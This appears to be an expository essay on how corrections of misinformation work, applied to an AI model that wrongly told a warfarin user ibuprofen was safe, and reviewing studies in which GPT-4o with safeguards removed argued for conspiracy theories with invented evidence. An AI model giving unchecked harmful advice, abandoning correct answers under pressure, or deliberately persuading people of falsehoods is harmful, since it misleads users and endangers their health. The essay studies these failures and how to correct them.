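If she discounts only the retraction, the odds fall from 27:7 to 18:7, and most of the false belief remains. If she discounts both statements to the same reliability, they cancel out, whatever that reliability is.

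Without other evidence, she should discount both statements. She is right to trust the assistant less after it contradicts itself. If the two statements were independent, a source that is right 90% of the time would contradict itself 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and one that is right 60% of the time would do so 48% of the time. But she cannot infer from the contradiction which statement was wrong, and it is a mistake to assume that it was the retraction simply because it came later.

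In practice, the two statements are rarely independent, since whoever makes the retraction knows about the original claim. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) argues that this dependence can make continued influence rational. Its model is a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to link the truth of the claim, the reliability of the source and the two statements, with the second statement depending partly on the first. An earlier version, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019), filled in the probabilities with estimates from 101 participants. In that model, belief in the claim stayed above its starting level after a retraction, and the source's reliability fell. According to the 2019 paper, continued influence would be irrational if the sources were entirely independent.

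To see why dependence matters, suppose that an assistant withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones when users object. It is then only 1.5 times as likely to withdraw a wrong answer as a right one, and if its original answers are still 90% reliable, the correct final belief is 0.72. To bring her back to 0.30, the assistant would have to withdraw wrong answers nine times as often as right ones, for example 45% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The model that Naveed and Fain tested gave up many correct answers under pressure, so it would probably not reach that ratio.

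### Do people reason this way?

The participants' answers only partly fit the model. Participants read four short news stories, including one about a car accident that a police officer blamed on a driver who was drunk or speeding. In some versions the source of the claim later withdrew it, and in others a different source did. Participants who had read a claim and its retraction still agreed more with statements based on the claim than participants who had never read it, whichever source withdrew it. They also rated a source that contradicted itself as less reliable, as the model predicted.

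When Madsen and colleagues asked directly how probable the claim was, however, participants gave answers below the starting level, while the model predicted answers above it. The starting level is uncertain because the researchers inferred it from another group's answers. Still, participants seem to have rejected the claim when asked about it but relied on it when answering other questions, much like the readers of the fire story. A single rational judgment about the source does not easily explain this split. Desai and colleagues report that many participants accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few carried out the full calculation. The model may therefore be a better account of what it is reasonable to believe than of how people form their beliefs.

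Other experiments support the more modest idea that people consider who is speaking. In four experiments summarised in the Usher Institute's *belief updating in the face of misinformation*, Sanna and Lagnado found that people took into account the reliability of both the source of the falsehood and the source of the retraction. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) also treats it as rational for a falsehood to keep influencing people when the source of the retraction is less credible than the original source.

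### When it is reasonable to keep some of the belief

The firefighter students believed the researchers' retraction, so distrust of it can't justify their keeping their theories. But Anderson and colleagues allow that some of them may have had good reasons. A fictitious case can point someone to a real mechanism they had overlooked, or remind them of genuine evidence, such as a news report about an actual firefighter. That evidence still has value even though the case that prompted it was invented.

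But the students moved in opposite directions, depending on which booklet they happened to get. Risk-taking cannot be both more and less helpful to firefighters than the students had thought, so at least one group must have moved away from the truth. Each group had looked for reasons on only one side and then treated them as a fair sample.

The same test works for a user. Suppose that after the assistant's first answer, the woman on warfarin decided that ibuprofen must be mild because shops sell it without a prescription. Shops do sell it that way, and she didn't learn this from the assistant. But if the assistant had told her from the start that the combination was dangerous, she would probably have thought of reasons for that instead, such as her doctor's warnings about new medicines. Her reason deserves some weight, but less than it seems to, because she looked for it only after the assistant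 had given her a conclusion to explain. If she had read a pharmacist's advice on the combination before asking the assistant, she could reasonably keep relying on that advice.

### What the assistant would have to say about its error

A return to 0.30 was the right result for the students' theories and the invented test scores, because the researchers were admitting only that they had provided no evidence, not claiming that the opposite was true. An assistant that has discovered the danger of ibuprofen needs to lower the woman's belief further. If it had said "not P" at first, with 90% reliability, her belief would have fallen from 0.30 to about 0.05. A retraction that only cancels the claim therefore leaves a residual influence of about 25 points, and someone with a sore knee might take the pills on a 30% chance that they are safe.

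The assistant can get her close to 0.05 only by putting her in the last row of the table, where she discounts the claim and trusts the retraction. "Sorry, you're right, I was mistaken" gives her no reason to treat the two statements differently. A general admission that it sometimes makes mistakes doesn't either, because it applies equally to the correction. She needs to know what was wrong with the first answer and why the second is better: "I told you ibuprofen was safe without looking anything up. I have now read the leaflet for your warfarin, which warns against taking the two together because of the risk of bleeding. Here is the passage." This gives her a reason to distrust only the first answer, and she can check the second without relying on the assistant.

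An explanation of the error may do little without that new evidence. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, showed 365 Americans the fire story as a series of social media posts. Some read no correction, some read a simple one, and some read a correction that also said the false report came from an honest mistake or a lie. People who read no correction blamed the paint and gas about three times as often as those who read one, but there was no evidence that either explanation worked better than the simple correction. A second experiment with 158 people, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result. The estimates do not rule out a moderate effect. In the first experiment, readers who learned of an honest mistake could plausibly have referred to the false cause anywhere from 44% less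 to 32% more often than readers of the simple correction.

These results count against the idea that users will reach the right level of trust as soon as they learn the first answer was wrong. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that physical evidence against the claim might work better than a story about someone's misunderstanding or deceit. In the warfarin case, this would mean giving more space to the leaflet than to the apology.

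The assistant must also avoid inventing a cause for its mistake. The researchers in the false-feedback experiments knew where the false scores came from because they had made them up, but a language model often cannot identify why it produced a wrong answer. A plausible explanation, such as that it confused ibuprofen with paracetamol, could easily be another falsehood. The assistant can more reliably report facts that the conversation records, such as whether it consulted a source before it answered.

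Even after a full account of the error, the woman still has the reasons she came up with herself. Anderson and colleagues proposed, but did not test, asking people after a debriefing to consider how they would explain the opposite of what they had come to believe. The assistant could combine this with a process debriefing. It could ask what had made the first answer seem right to her, warn her that such reasons can keep a mistaken idea convincing after the evidence for it is gone, and then address her reasons. For example, if she had assumed ibuprofen was safe because shops sell it without a prescription, the assistant could explain that it is fairly safe for most people, but most people do not take warfarin.

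## The headline experiments: when the correction comes and how often the falsehood was heard

In most of the experiments on warehouse fires and false scores, researchers corrected a claim and tested people in the same session. An assistant may take days to discover its error and may have repeated it many times by then, and its correction has to last. Experiments with news headlines and other short claims are more informative about these conditions, because researchers can easily vary when people see a correction and how often they see the claim.

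### Labels before, during and after a headline

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) ran two nearly identical experiments with 2,683 participants in total. Each participant read 36 headlines from social media, half of them true and half fabricated, and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. One group saw a "true" or "false" label just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after giving their rating. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels.

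| When the label appeared | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no label | Rated accuracy of false headlines, compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second | 0.04 points higher (not significant) |
| Alongside the headline | 8.6% fewer | 0.08 points lower |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer | 0.12 points lower |

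The percentages in the middle column are relative. If people who saw no labels misjudged 12 of the 36 headlines, people who saw the labels afterwards would misjudge about 9.

Brashier and colleagues think the later labels worked best because they acted as feedback. A reader who has just rated a headline learns from the label whether her guess was right, while a reader who sees the label first has no guess to check. People remember feedback better when it surprises them, which can happen when a confident guess turns out wrong or a hesitant one turns out right.

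The result also counts against the idea that corrections fail because people refuse to give up existing beliefs. Readers who saw the label first had no belief to give up, yet they did worst. Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and its correction, and that the correction fades from memory.

For false headlines alone, however, labels shown afterwards were not significantly better than labels shown alongside. Showing labels afterwards had the clearest advantage for true headlines, which people believed more if a "true" label had followed them. A developer who needs to undo a false claim can therefore conclude only that a correction afterwards works about as well as a label at the time. The effect on false headlines was also small, at 0.12 points on a 1-to-4 scale.

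The result for true headlines may still be useful to an assistant that has given five answers and found one of them wrong. Brashier and colleagues mention the risk that readers who see "false" labels on some stories will assume the unlabelled ones are accurate. Similarly, a user who sees one answer corrected may assume the assistant has checked the other four. The assistant could say which answers it has confirmed and which it hasn't. This is an extrapolation, since the labels in the experiment came from the researchers, not from the source of the headlines.

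### How long the error goes uncorrected

Whether a label comes before or after a claim is a separate question from how long a falsehood goes uncorrected and how long the correction lasts. Suppose an assistant tells the woman on warfarin on Monday that ibuprofen is safe and corrects itself on Wednesday, and her knee next hurts a month later. The error went uncorrected for two days, and she has to remember the correction for a month. Brashier and colleagues placed the labels right before, during or right after each headline, so their experiments cannot show what a two-day delay would do.

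Rich and Zaragoza (2020), in *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, corrected a mistaken news report either minutes after people read it or two days later, and found no evidence that the timing mattered. Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, notes that Miller and colleagues compared the same intervals in 2022 and also found no significant overall difference.

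A longer delay may make a correction somewhat less effective. Jia gave 86 students short stories and corrected a falsehood in them immediately, a day later or a week later. When the correction offered an alternative explanation, students corrected after a week relied on the falsehood more in their inferences than the other two groups did. When the correction came from an authority, a week's delay was worse than a day's but not significantly worse than no delay. The groups had only 25 to 31 students each, so this is weak evidence. Ahn, Bergan and colleagues (2023) found that corrections affected the accuracy of people's beliefs both shortly after they saw a falsehood and about a week later, so a late correction is still worth sending.

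Studies of delayed corrections can mislead if everyone takes the final test on the same day. Suppose two groups read a false claim on 1 March. One group gets a correction that day, the other gets it on 8 March, and both take a test on 9 March. The first group has had eight days to forget its correction, and the second has had one. If the two groups score the same, the delay may still have done harm that was masked by the second group's fresher memory of the correction.

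These experiments also leave out most of what happens while a real error goes uncorrected. Participants had no reason to do anything with a news story between sessions, whereas the woman on warfarin takes ibuprofen every day, recommends it to her brother and thinks of more reasons why it must be safe. Even if a two-day delay doesn't affect how well a correction changes her belief, it leaves her at risk of bleeding for two more days.

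### How long a correction lasts

A correction's effect fades over time much more reliably than delaying the correction weakens it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested corrections that lost about half their effect within a month. These corrections averaged 57 words, repeated the claim, labelled it false, cited a reputable source and explained the error. Belief regression can therefore occur even after a good refutation.

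Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that people who had forgotten the corrections regressed more. The correlation between regression and poor memory a month later was 0.58. Because neither measure was perfectly reliable, the researchers calculated that even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.72. After adjusting for this, they estimated that memory accounted for 66% of the variation in regression, compared with about 34% without the adjustment. Of the people who thought a false claim was true after a month, 78% had correctly labelled it false right after the correction.

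This evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured people's memory but did not manipulate it. Someone who can't remember whether the researchers called a claim true or false may guess from what she now believes, which would also make memory and belief correlate. The order of the memory and belief questions made no difference, but that doesn't rule out such guessing.

Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, found a similar link with headlines. They tested 351 people right after the corrections and again a week later. Belief in the false headlines rose to the extent that people no longer recognised them as corrected.

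Rich and Zaragoza's results don't fit this account so well. In all three of their experiments, belief in the mistaken report rose over the two days after the correction, although people still remembered the correction. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) may help explain this. In its two experiments with 6,983 participants, the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks. Yonsei University's summary of this research, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), suggests that people don't necessarily forget the truth but stop having it "top of mind". A person could then report the correction when a researcher asks about it, but not think of it when the false claim comes up. Over a month, she might forget it too. This would reconcile the findings, but it is a conjecture.

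Chae and colleagues also tested reminders. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *lessons learned extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*, these asked people to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without showing the full fact-check again. The effect of a fact-check alone weakened after about five to seven days, while people who received reminders were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. That is a gain from a small intervention, but two weeks is short for someone who takes warfarin for years. Changes in belief can last longer. Conversations in which a chatbot argued against people's conspiracy theories reduced belief for at least two months.

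### Why a repeated claim seems truer

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in 1977. They gave students three lists of 60 plausible trivia statements, two weeks apart, and asked how confident they were that each was true. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and average confidence in those rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Confidence in the statements that appeared only once stayed steady.

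The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. They may also infer from its familiarity that many other people believe it. Knowing the correct answer does not fully protect them. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repetition could make people more inclined to believe that a sari is a short plaid skirt worn by Scots, even when they knew that such a skirt is called a kilt.

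The first repetition in the 1977 experiment added more confidence than the second. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, likewise expect the first encounter with a claim to add the most familiarity and each later one to add less. An assistant's tenth statement that ibuprofen is safe would then add much less confidence than its second. But repetitions in a conversation differ from those in a trivia list, because an assistant may add a new reason or apply the claim to a new decision each time.

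Familiarity could also contribute to belief regression, because it outlasts memory for details such as who corrected a claim and why. Several weeks after the correction, the idea that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin may still feel familiar to the woman when she no longer remembers that the assistant withdrew it.

### Repeating the retraction

If repeating a falsehood strengthens its influence, repeating a retraction might make it more effective too. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011) tested this with the warehouse fire in *Correcting false information in memory*. Participants read a report that stated once or three times that dangerous materials in the closet had caused the fire, then retracted this once, three times or not at all. Another group never read the false claim. Participants answered questions ten minutes later, according to the World Bank's *Misinformation and its consequences*,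 which describes the study in detail.

Readers who saw the falsehood three times used it more than those who saw it once. Three retractions worked substantially better than one when the report they read had stated the falsehood three times, but no better when it had stated it once. Even three retractions did not bring readers' use of the falsehood close to that of the group that had never read it, although the readers remembered the retraction.

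A second experiment varied attention instead of repetition. Some participants had to memorise a seven-digit number while they read the false claim or the retraction, and others only read the number aloud. When people had read the falsehood with full attention, a retraction had no significant effect if they were distracted while reading it, but otherwise reduced their use of the falsehood. A correction in the middle of a long reply about something else might therefore have little effect, although keeping a number in mind is not quite the same as skimming a reply.

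The researchers also built a simple computer model in which people answer from a random sample of what they remember. According to the World Bank account, retractions in the model are reasonably effective only if there are as many of them as false statements. This fits the finding that extra retractions made no difference after a single false statement. But the experiment compared only one repetition with three, within a single session, so it cannot show whether an error stated ten times needs ten corrections.

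The researchers suggest that a falsehood becomes stronger when several seemingly independent sources repeat it than when only one does. An assistant's repetitions all come from one source, and its later replies may simply build on the first. A user who recognises this has little reason to treat eight statements as eight pieces of evidence. The claim may still seem more familiar to her, and therefore truer, because the illusory truth effect doesn't depend on her judging the repetitions to be good evidence.

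### The fear of repeating the myth

Because of the illusory truth effect, some psychologists worried that a correction which repeats a myth could strengthen belief in it, a possibility they called the familiarity backfire effect. According to Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, who gave people a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, readers misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts. They also viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had not seen the flyer.

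In a related experiment, people were more likely to misremember myths as facts after repeated retractions than after single ones, but only if they were older adults tested three days later. The experiment had no group that never saw the claims, so it could not show whether retracting them left people worse off than saying nothing. Even so, experts commonly advised teachers, journalists and science communicators not to repeat the misinformation they were correcting.

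Later experiments gave little support to this advice. Cameron and colleagues tested several corrections of flu-vaccine myths, including the original flyer, and measured beliefs again after a week. All of them reduced misconceptions. The format that set myths against facts did best, and the one that gave only the facts did worst. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used more reliable measures to rerun a different vaccine experiment that had reported a backfire effect, and failed to replicate the effect. The new experiment included a version that only listed the myths and labelled them as myths, which should have been especially likely to backfire.

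A correction could also backfire by introducing people to a myth they had never heard, if they later remembered only the myth. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using claims that few people had heard. Some participants saw only fact-checks, which repeated each false claim with the word "FALSE" and gave no explanation. A week later, these participants did not have stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claims nor the fact-checks. The results varied somewhat between experiments, but overall they were substantial evidence against a backfire effect.

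A correction may backfire, increasing reliance on the false claim, when readers doubt it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found no backfire immediately or after a week in its first two experiments. The third used stories chosen to make readers sceptical of the correction, and found mixed evidence of backfire. Users could similarly doubt an assistant that has already contradicted itself several times, which is another reason for it to give evidence with its correction.

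Repeating the false claim in a correction can also help, because the reader has the claim and the correction in mind at once and can see that they conflict. In a 2017 experiment by Ecker and two colleagues, corrections that repeated the falsehood reduced its influence more than corrections that avoided it. *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* (Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim, 2022) found that reminders of fake headlines improved people's memory and the accuracy of their beliefs.

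Corrections may be more memorable when they give the true detail as well as the false one. In one headline pair that Wahlheim and colleagues used, the false version named Virginia as the top recipient of federal money and the true version named California. In a pilot experiment, people best remembered that a headline had been corrected when they saw both details, and worst when they saw only the false one, labelled as false. But corrections that included the false detail reduced belief more right away than those without it, whether or not the true detail followed. In the main experiments, people saw corrections with both details for 16 seconds and the others for 8, so any advantage there could come partly from the extra time.

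### An error the assistant has restated for two weeks

Suppose the woman on warfarin has been asking an assistant for help with her knee for two weeks. The assistant first told her that ibuprofen was safe for her, then included it in an exercise plan, a shopping list and a packing list for a trip. In all, it has endorsed taking the two drugs together eight times. It then reads the leaflet for her warfarin and discovers the error.

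A developer can learn something from the headline experiments about what the assistant should do next, but can't apply their numbers to the woman's case. The participants read short statements chosen by researchers and had little personal stake in them, while the woman asked the question herself, was given reasons for the answer and acted on it. Her belief could be harder to change than a belief about a headline, or the danger could make the correction more memorable.

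The assistant should correct itself immediately, mainly because of the risk of bleeding while she is taking ibuprofen. This reason does not depend on extrapolating from headlines. Brashier and colleagues raise the possibility that a longer gap between claim and correction could help people remember the correction, because delayed feedback sometimes works better than immediate feedback, but that is a poor reason to wait while she is still taking the drug.

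The correction should come at the start of the reply and name the false claim: "I told you several times that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, and I put it in your exercise plan and both lists. That was wrong. The leaflet for your warfarin warns against taking them together because of the risk of serious bleeding. Please stop taking the ibuprofen and call your doctor or warfarin clinic today." Experiments with headlines, vaccine myths and news reports provide good support for naming the claim, and applying their results to a conversation is a fairly small extrapolation. A vaguer correction, such as "Some of my earlier advice about pain relief was out of date", would avoid repeating the myth, but the user might not realise which advice it meant.

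Wahlheim and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people saw a false headline either once or twice. After two exposures, showing people the false detail again improved their memory of the truth more than prompting them to recall that detail, while prompting worked better after one exposure. An assistant that has endorsed ibuprofen eight times should therefore probably restate its error rather than ask the user to remember it. This is a larger extrapolation, because it goes from two exposures to eight and from headlines to advice.

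One correction is unlikely to be enough, but the experiments don't establish exactly how many are needed. The 2011 fire experiment supports retracting a repeated claim more than once, and the studies of durability suggest spreading the reminders out. The assistant could give the full correction once, remind her after about a week, and mention it again whenever she asks about pain or medicines. Eight reminders in a row would match the number of errors but do little for what she remembers next month. The one-week interval is extrapolated from the finding that the effects of fact-checks fade after five to seven days. None of these experiments repeated a falsehood over weeks and then spread corrections over the following weeks.

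The assistant should also replace the exercise plan and the two lists. Otherwise she may reread the false advice every time she packs or shops, long after she has forgotten the correction. An assistant with persistent memory must also correct its saved notes, or it may repeat the error in a new conversation. Headline experiments include nothing like these documents, so this advice rests on the illusory truth effect and on the risk that she will follow an old list.

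For the weekly reminder, the assistant could ask her which painkillers she now thinks are safe with her warfarin, then tell her whether she is right. If Brashier and colleagues are correct about feedback, answering first should help her remember the correction. This is the most speculative step, because their participants rated each headline before first seeing its label, whereas she would already have received the correction. Even if answering didn't help her memory, it would show the assistant whether the false belief had returned.

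## Chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory and then corrected it

Unlike a headline or trivia statement, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot can talk with one person at length, answer her doubts and keep supplying new evidence. A falsehood it argues for might therefore be more convincing than a headline and harder to undo. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported the first three. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. People who had heard the case for the theory then had a second conversation, which corrected the first.

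### Persuading people who were undecided

The researchers asked each participant to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, describe it, and rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). They analysed only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75, which left out firm believers and firm sceptics. Common topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the 9/11 attacks and COVID-19. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

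Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had almost all of its safeguards removed and was permitted to make false claims. Average belief rose by 13.6 points, from about 55, when the chatbot argued for a theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. These effects did not differ significantly in size, but changes of 40 points or more were more common among people who heard the case against their theory (16%) than among those who heard the case for it (7%).

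Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points.

Participants also preferred the chatbot that misled them. In Study 1 they rated its arguments stronger than those of the debunking chatbot and found it more informative and collaborative. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people who heard the case against their theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading chatbot confirmed their suspicions while the debunking chatbot challenged them. A developer who looks for misleading conversations among dissatisfied users would probably miss these.

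### The second conversation

The correction started with a written notice that the chatbot might have given false or misleading information. Participants answered questions to confirm that they understood this. They then chatted with a separate copy of the model. The researchers gave this copy the transcript of the first conversation and the first chatbot's instructions. They told it to identify the false claims and rebut each one with detailed facts that the participant could check.

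One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. After the first chatbot presented invented evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. The second chatbot then rebutted the false claims and explained that the trails are contrails, or condensation from aircraft, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

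Most people moved much less than this. The table gives the average changes, in points out of 100. The figures differ slightly from what simple subtraction would give because they come from separate statistical estimates.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after the case for the theory | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Final belief, compared with the start | 5.8 lower | 3.2 lower |
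| Share undone | 141% | 129% |
| Final belief of people who heard only the case against the theory, compared with the start | 12.1 lower | 12.9 lower |

In Study 1, the chatbot raised average belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2, undoing about 141% of the increase. Average belief still ended at about 49 out of 100, so participants were roughly as unsure as they had been at the start about theories that were nearly all false. An average below the starting level also doesn't show that every participant returned to their own.

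The fourth study used models available in 2026. One of them, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Where models did raise belief, corrections again reversed the increase. Corrections also preserved the effect of debunking, which suggests that they need not disturb the beliefs of people who had already heard the truth. This is useful to a developer who can't tell exactly which users its model misled.

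Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a theory made the posts considerably more accurate, but hearing the case for it changed them little. People may hesitate to post a theory publicly even after a chatbot has made it seem more likely. The woman on warfarin had no such reason to hesitate when she told her brother about ibuprofen.

### A gap of about six points

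People who heard only the case against their theory are a rough substitute for C, the group that receives correct information without being misled first. Their final belief in the theory was 6 points lower in Study 1, and almost 10 points lower in Study 2, than that of people who heard the case for the theory and then the correction. Both gaps may be a lingering effect of the case for the theory, but the conversations also differed in other ways.

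The debunking chatbot had to lower belief in the theory and could choose the best arguments against it. The correcting chatbot had to answer the false claims made earlier. If those claims had little to do with the theory's main weakness, the correction might not have addressed that weakness. Part of the gap could therefore come from the correcting chatbot's narrower task rather than the earlier deception.

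The debunking chatbot could also make false claims, and 11.8% of its checkable claims in Study 1 were clearly false. Participants in group C, by contrast, should receive only correct information. This difference probably matters little, because a debunking chatbot in Study 3 that had to be truthful still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

Other differences may have made the gap look too small. The corrected participants had just read that an AI might have misled them and had answered questions about it, so some may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers expected them to. A cleaner experiment would present the same factual case against a theory to two groups, one that had just heard the case for it and one that had just chatted about something else. Any difference between the groups afterwards would be the influence that remained after the correction.

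The misleading conversations could also have a lasting influence on beliefs that the correction did not address. In Study 1, they increased belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. The final rating covered only the participant's chosen theory, so it cannot show whether belief in the others came back down.

### What the researchers could do that a developer might not

The chatbot corrected the falsehood within minutes, so participants had no time to act on it, tell anyone about it or think of more reasons to believe it.

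The researchers also labelled the correction openly. The notice gave participants a reason to discount the first chatbot and trust the second. In the Bayesian example, that combination would bring the woman on warfarin closest to the truth. A developer can copy this only if it is willing to tell users that its product misled them. Nobody in the experiment received only the notice or only the rebuttal, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

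Finally, the correcting chatbot was told in its instructions that the participant had heard false claims from a misaligned AI, and it could read what that AI had been trying to do, so it did not have to discover the problem itself. An assistant continuing its own conversation has none of this help, although a chatbot did correct its own mistake in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026).

In Study 1, a modified version of GPT-4o without its safeguards wrote both the falsehoods and the corrections, so correcting the falsehoods didn't require a better model. A developer that has identified misleading conversations could therefore reasonably give each transcript to a fresh instance of its model, explain what was wrong and have it draft a rebuttal for that user. The experiments support this fairly directly for beliefs that are a few minutes old, but they provide much less evidence about beliefs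 that users have held for weeks.

### Firmer beliefs and later tests

The misleading chatbot in Study 1 raised people's belief from about 55 to about 69, still well short of conviction. For firmer beliefs, the best evidence comes from experiments in which a chatbot argued against theories that people already held. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers describe a theory and their reasons for accepting it. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds, while others chatted with it about an unrelated topic. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Among those who discussed their theory, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second.

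These falls are about as large as those among undecided people, but they start from a higher level. In the first experiment, 27.4% of people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards believing it. Suppose an assistant gradually raised a user's belief from 50 to 90. A 15-point correction, as strong as those in the experiments, would undo only 15 / 40, or about 38%, of that rise. This is only an illustration, because the believers in the 2024 study had not got their theories from a chatbot.

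Belief had not changed significantly when the researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and after two months. That is much better than the usual regression in belief. But *Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset made some reported values hard to reproduce, and that the paper and its published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the journal is still evaluating a reanalysis by the three researchers, which matches the original results in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

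Newer experiments by some of the same researchers have found immediate effects of similar size, so the doubt matters most for the two-month result. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, provides a second test of durability with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers studied 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and contacted 896 of them again after five or six weeks. Among people who had talked with the debunking chatbot, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and then rose slightly to 70.3. By Swire-Thompson and colleagues' formula, belief regression is (70.3 − 67.4) / (82.3 − 67.4), or 0.19. The corrections that Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested scored 0.49 after a month.

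This comparison makes the chatbot look somewhat more effective than it was. When Rabb and colleagues instead measured how well each person's immediate change predicted their change a month later, about 49% of the effect remained. They attribute most of the loss to the comparison group, whose ratings fell over the month without any debunking. Some of the people who talked with the chatbot would presumably have lowered their ratings anyway.

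Neither study tested anyone who had first heard a chatbot argue for the theory. Someone who hears a chatbot argue for a theory and then correct itself remembers a detailed case on each side. If the two cases compete in memory, as research on the continued influence effect suggests, the correction's effect could fade faster than that of ordinary debunking. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did not contact their participants again, so whether this happens is unknown.

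### What does the work in a rebuttal

A correcting chatbot might succeed because of its arguments, its apparent neutrality, its patience or the length of its replies. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief |
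|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The chatbot informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know beforehand that it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The chatbot uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without evidence, the chatbot told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and it lost about two thirds of its effect. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects.

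In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, some participants received a single message tailored to their beliefs instead of a conversation. The message had an estimated 79% of a conversation's effect, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to about 100%. A developer could therefore send tailored rebuttals by email or in-app notice to the many users who will never return to a conversation that misled them. The developer can also be open about its purpose, since announcing the chatbot's aim in advance did not detectably weaken the effect.

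Labeling a belief a conspiracy theory weakens it much less than a full conversation does. Rabb and colleagues told one group only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. Compared with people who chatted about working from home, this group's belief fell by about 4 points, while the full conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points. This fits the usual finding that refutations work better than retractions that don't explain why a claim is false.

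Trust in the chatbot matters too, but less than the evidence. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of belief change. Among people with fairly low trust, belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in the comparison group. A user who has lost some faith in her assistant may therefore still respond to good evidence. Her case differs slightly, though, because the low-trust participants were wary of AI in general and had not recently caught this chatbot in an error.

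### When every statement was true

If evidence is mainly what changes people's minds, a correction could be less effective when the first conversation contained few false statements to answer. Costello and colleagues created this situation in Study 3 of the persuasion experiments by telling GPT-4o to argue for or against theories as before, but with only accurate and truthful arguments. Among 818 participants, arguing for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2. Arguing against a theory was about as effective as before.

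The instruction therefore removed much of the harm, and a deployer could easily add it to a system prompt, though someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out. The instruction worked partly because the chatbot sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. In the earlier version of the paper, the chatbot failed to advocate for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

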